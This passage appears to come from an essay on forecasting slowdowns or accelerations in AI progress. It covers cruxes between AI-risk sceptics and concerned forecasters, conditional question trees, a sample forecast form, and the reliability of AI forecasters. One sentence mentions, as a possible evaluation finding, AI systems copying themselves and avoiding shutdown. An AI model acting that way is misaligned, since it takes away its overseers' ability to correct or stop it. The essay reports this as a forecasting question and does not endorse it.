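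The institute has begun to ask more directly, designing its fourth round of questions around the idea that AI will speed up AI research. In the eighth round, it repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, the first time it had reused one. Repeating a question lets readers compare the same panel's answers before and after new evidence.

### Early observations that divide two sides

People who disagree about the distant future can look for a nearer event they also disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this in spring 2023. Eleven people who were concerned about AI worked for eight weeks with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

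A crux is useful only under certain conditions, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about whether AI progress will slow down by 2030. Ann gives some early sign a probability of a, and Ben gives it b. Ben would put the chance of a slowdown at B₁ if the sign appeared and B₀ if it didn't. Ben's present probability is then bB₁ + (1 − b)B₀. Ann expects Ben's later probability to be aB₁ + (1 − a)B₀, so the change that Ann expects in Ben's view is

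(a − b) × (B₁ − B₀)

If Ann thinks a sign of a slowdown has a 70% chance of appearing, Ben might think it has only a 20% chance. Ben would put the probability of the slowdown at 50% if the sign appeared and 12.5% if it didn't, so he now puts it at 20%. Ann expects his estimate to rise to about 39% on average. She would expect no change on average if she and Ben agreed on the probability of the sign, or if his estimate wouldn't depend on it.

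The study's participants found few cruxes that met both conditions. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants could expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

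Part of the reason is that the two sides expected similar things before 2030 and very different things later. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Nothing observed in 2030 could do much to settle that disagreement. Two people who disagree about a slowdown by 2029 will probably find better cruxes, because the causes they have in mind should be visible sooner.

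The institute built its conditional trees to search for such questions systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change this probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact resolution criteria.

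Eight superforecasters then gave each event a probability and said how their view would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is high only if an event is reasonably likely and would change forecasters' views. They expressed this as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether the extinction would happen. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, scored 6.3%. The highest score among ten popular questions from forecasting websites was 0.28%.

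Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That ratio is rough because it rests on quick judgments by only eight forecasters about very small probabilities. The method also takes a lot of work, which its authors suggest reducing with shorter interviews and help from language models.

METR's pilot study *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) compared two possible signs that AI progress would accelerate. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, experts put the chance of progress becoming three times as fast at 20.5%, and superforecasters put it at 18%. Forecasters would learn little from better-than-human results on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected AI to reach the top of that test by 2027.

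### A form for trend-break forecasts

A single form can combine these methods. The table shows it filled in, with illustrative probabilities, for two imaginary forecasters in December 2026, one expecting a slowdown and the other an acceleration. Both use the yearly gain in the highest ECI score, read from Epoch AI's page the following 31 March, and start from a rate of 14 points a year.

| | Slowdown | Acceleration |
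|---|---|---|
| Cause | Companies stop raising their spending on computing power | AI takes over most AI research |
| Rate after the break | Less than 7 points a year | At least 28 points a year |
| Break year | First of two calendar years in a row at the new rate | The same |
| 10% chance of a break by the end of | 2027 | 2027 |
| 25% chance by the end of | 2029 | 2028 |
| 50% chance by the end of | 2031 | 2031 |
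| Not before 2035, or never | 30% | 35% |
| Early sign, due by 31 December 2027 | At least two of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announce lower capital spending for 2028 | METR reports that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month |
| Chance of the sign | 25% | 40% |
| If it appears | Chance of a break by 2029 rises to 55% | Chance of a break by 2028 rises to 40% |
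| If it doesn't | That chance falls to 15% | That chance falls to 15% |
| The forecaster withdraws if | The sign appears, but the record still gains at least 14 points in each of the next two years | The sign appears, but the record gains less than 18 points in each of the next two years |

Forecasters need the row for "not before 2035, or never" because without it, those who think a break may be far off would have to put all their probability on the next few years or refuse to answer. Readers can also use the row to spot anyone who says a slowdown is inevitable but puts most of their probability there.

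If an early sign would raise the forecast, its absence must lower it. A forecaster who would become more confident of a slowdown after a spending cut, but no less confident without one, has made an arithmetical mistake. Forecasters can check for this quickly and without data by averaging the forecasts with and without the sign, weighted by the probability of each case. For the slowdown, 0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% equals 25%, the probability already given for a break by 2029.

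Everyone can score the early sign by January 2028, but a break in 2027 can't be confirmed until early 2029, because the new rate has to last two years. The sign is weaker evidence than the break, since a forecaster could be right about spending and wrong about its effect on AI.

The last row tests that effect. If spending falls and progress continues at the old pace, the forecaster's stated cause is probably wrong, even if some other slowdown arrives in 2031. Withdrawal stops the forecaster from claiming credit for that slowdown, but the original probabilities stay on the record and still count. If the sign never appears, the forecaster should fill in a new form with a new sign each year and keep the old forms public.

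### Disputed wording, long waits and poor questions

People who write resolution criteria can't foresee every case. In 2025 traders on the betting site Polymarket staked more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He then wore a jacket that some news organisations called a suit and others didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes this dispute and another over whether the American raid that captured Venezuela's president was an "invasion". In another case, someone briefly changed the map that a market used as its source, and the market paid out on a Russian advance that never happened.

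AI forecasts often use terms that people interpret differently. One prediction in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) was that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" from start to finish. The graders marked it partly right because scientists disagreed about how significant the discoveries were. One of the report's predictions for 2027 appears on the page only as "AGI 2027."

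A number from a named source prevents most of these arguments, and the growth bet shows how much can be settled in advance. But a numerical rule can give a silly result when something unexpected happens, whereas judges can use common sense. Marcus and Brundage rely on judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges must also decide what AI could do at reasonable cost (roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task), even if nobody has tried. A sensible compromise is to use a number where one exists and to name the arbiter before any dispute. The growth bet leaves the choice of arbiter for later.

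Long waits discourage people from betting carefully, or at all. When a prediction market opened on the IMO bet, one trader thought betting against it was a bargain and pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, but regretted that the money would be locked up for years. The trader turned out to be wrong. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) included the option of a series of two-year contracts instead of a single long one. Another proposal was to bet on what the market's price would be a few months later, which pays out sooner but rewards people for predicting what other traders will do.

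The winner of a bet on extreme acceleration may also have little use for the money. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a bet on fast economic growth before the end of the world and struggled to find a time when Yudkowsky could collect. Even in the milder case of the growth bet, someone who expects to be rich after an economic explosion has less reason to want the prize, so the odds they accept can understate what they believe.

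A precisely worded question can also miss what people care about. In a links post copied on a page titled *Miles Brundage*, Scott Alexander worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fall just short of writing a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. The crash bet had the opposite fault. Anthropic's revenue could have fallen by 90% from its level at the start of 2026, which any investor would have called a crash, and still have been more than twice the threshold.

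Cotra points out that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI, so a forecaster who asks only about those tasks will see faster progress than people see in work that is harder to specify. Forecasters can correct for this by asking about several measures, including one that needs some judgment to grade, such as organising a wedding.

### What AI forecasters add

AI systems can now do much of the work of answering dozens of linked questions, which until recently meant paying a team of skilled people for weeks. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters had probably caught up with skilled humans on ForecastBench, its test of standard forecasting questions. Telling the Future (2026) reports that AI forecasters also held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's Metaculus Cup. Its author, who works with a company that makes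 such a system, regards such tournaments as exhibition matches more than strict comparisons.

The main advantage of AI forecasters is how much work they can do. In half an hour, one can do research that would take the author a week. For one question, a system read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents. Someone using the form above could have an AI system check four companies' spending announcements every day, look for base rates in old technologies, or list the ways two readers might interpret "lower capital spending" differently.

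AI forecasters are less reliable on conditional questions, which the form also requires. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year before its post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement. They wouldn't say whether the systems were better or worse than an average intelligent person, but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

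A good conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. Suppose AI progress usually slows after companies cut spending. The cuts might cause the slowdown, or companies might cut spending because they have seen disappointing results from unreleased models. The cuts would be a useful early sign in both cases, but a government that limited spending would slow AI progress only in the first. A forecaster can try to separate the two by adding more conditions, such as whether the unreleased models were disappointing. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI.

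No one yet knows how well that works, because real events cannot be rerun. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe what follows.

These systems are weak at forecasting AI progress itself. In early summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it seemed to do so. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. According to the institute's experts, the forecaster then raises every estimate without working out what fast progress would lead to. For now, people who forecast a trend break can leave research and monitoring to AI, but they should compare its probabilities with a simple extrapolation of the trend before relying on them.
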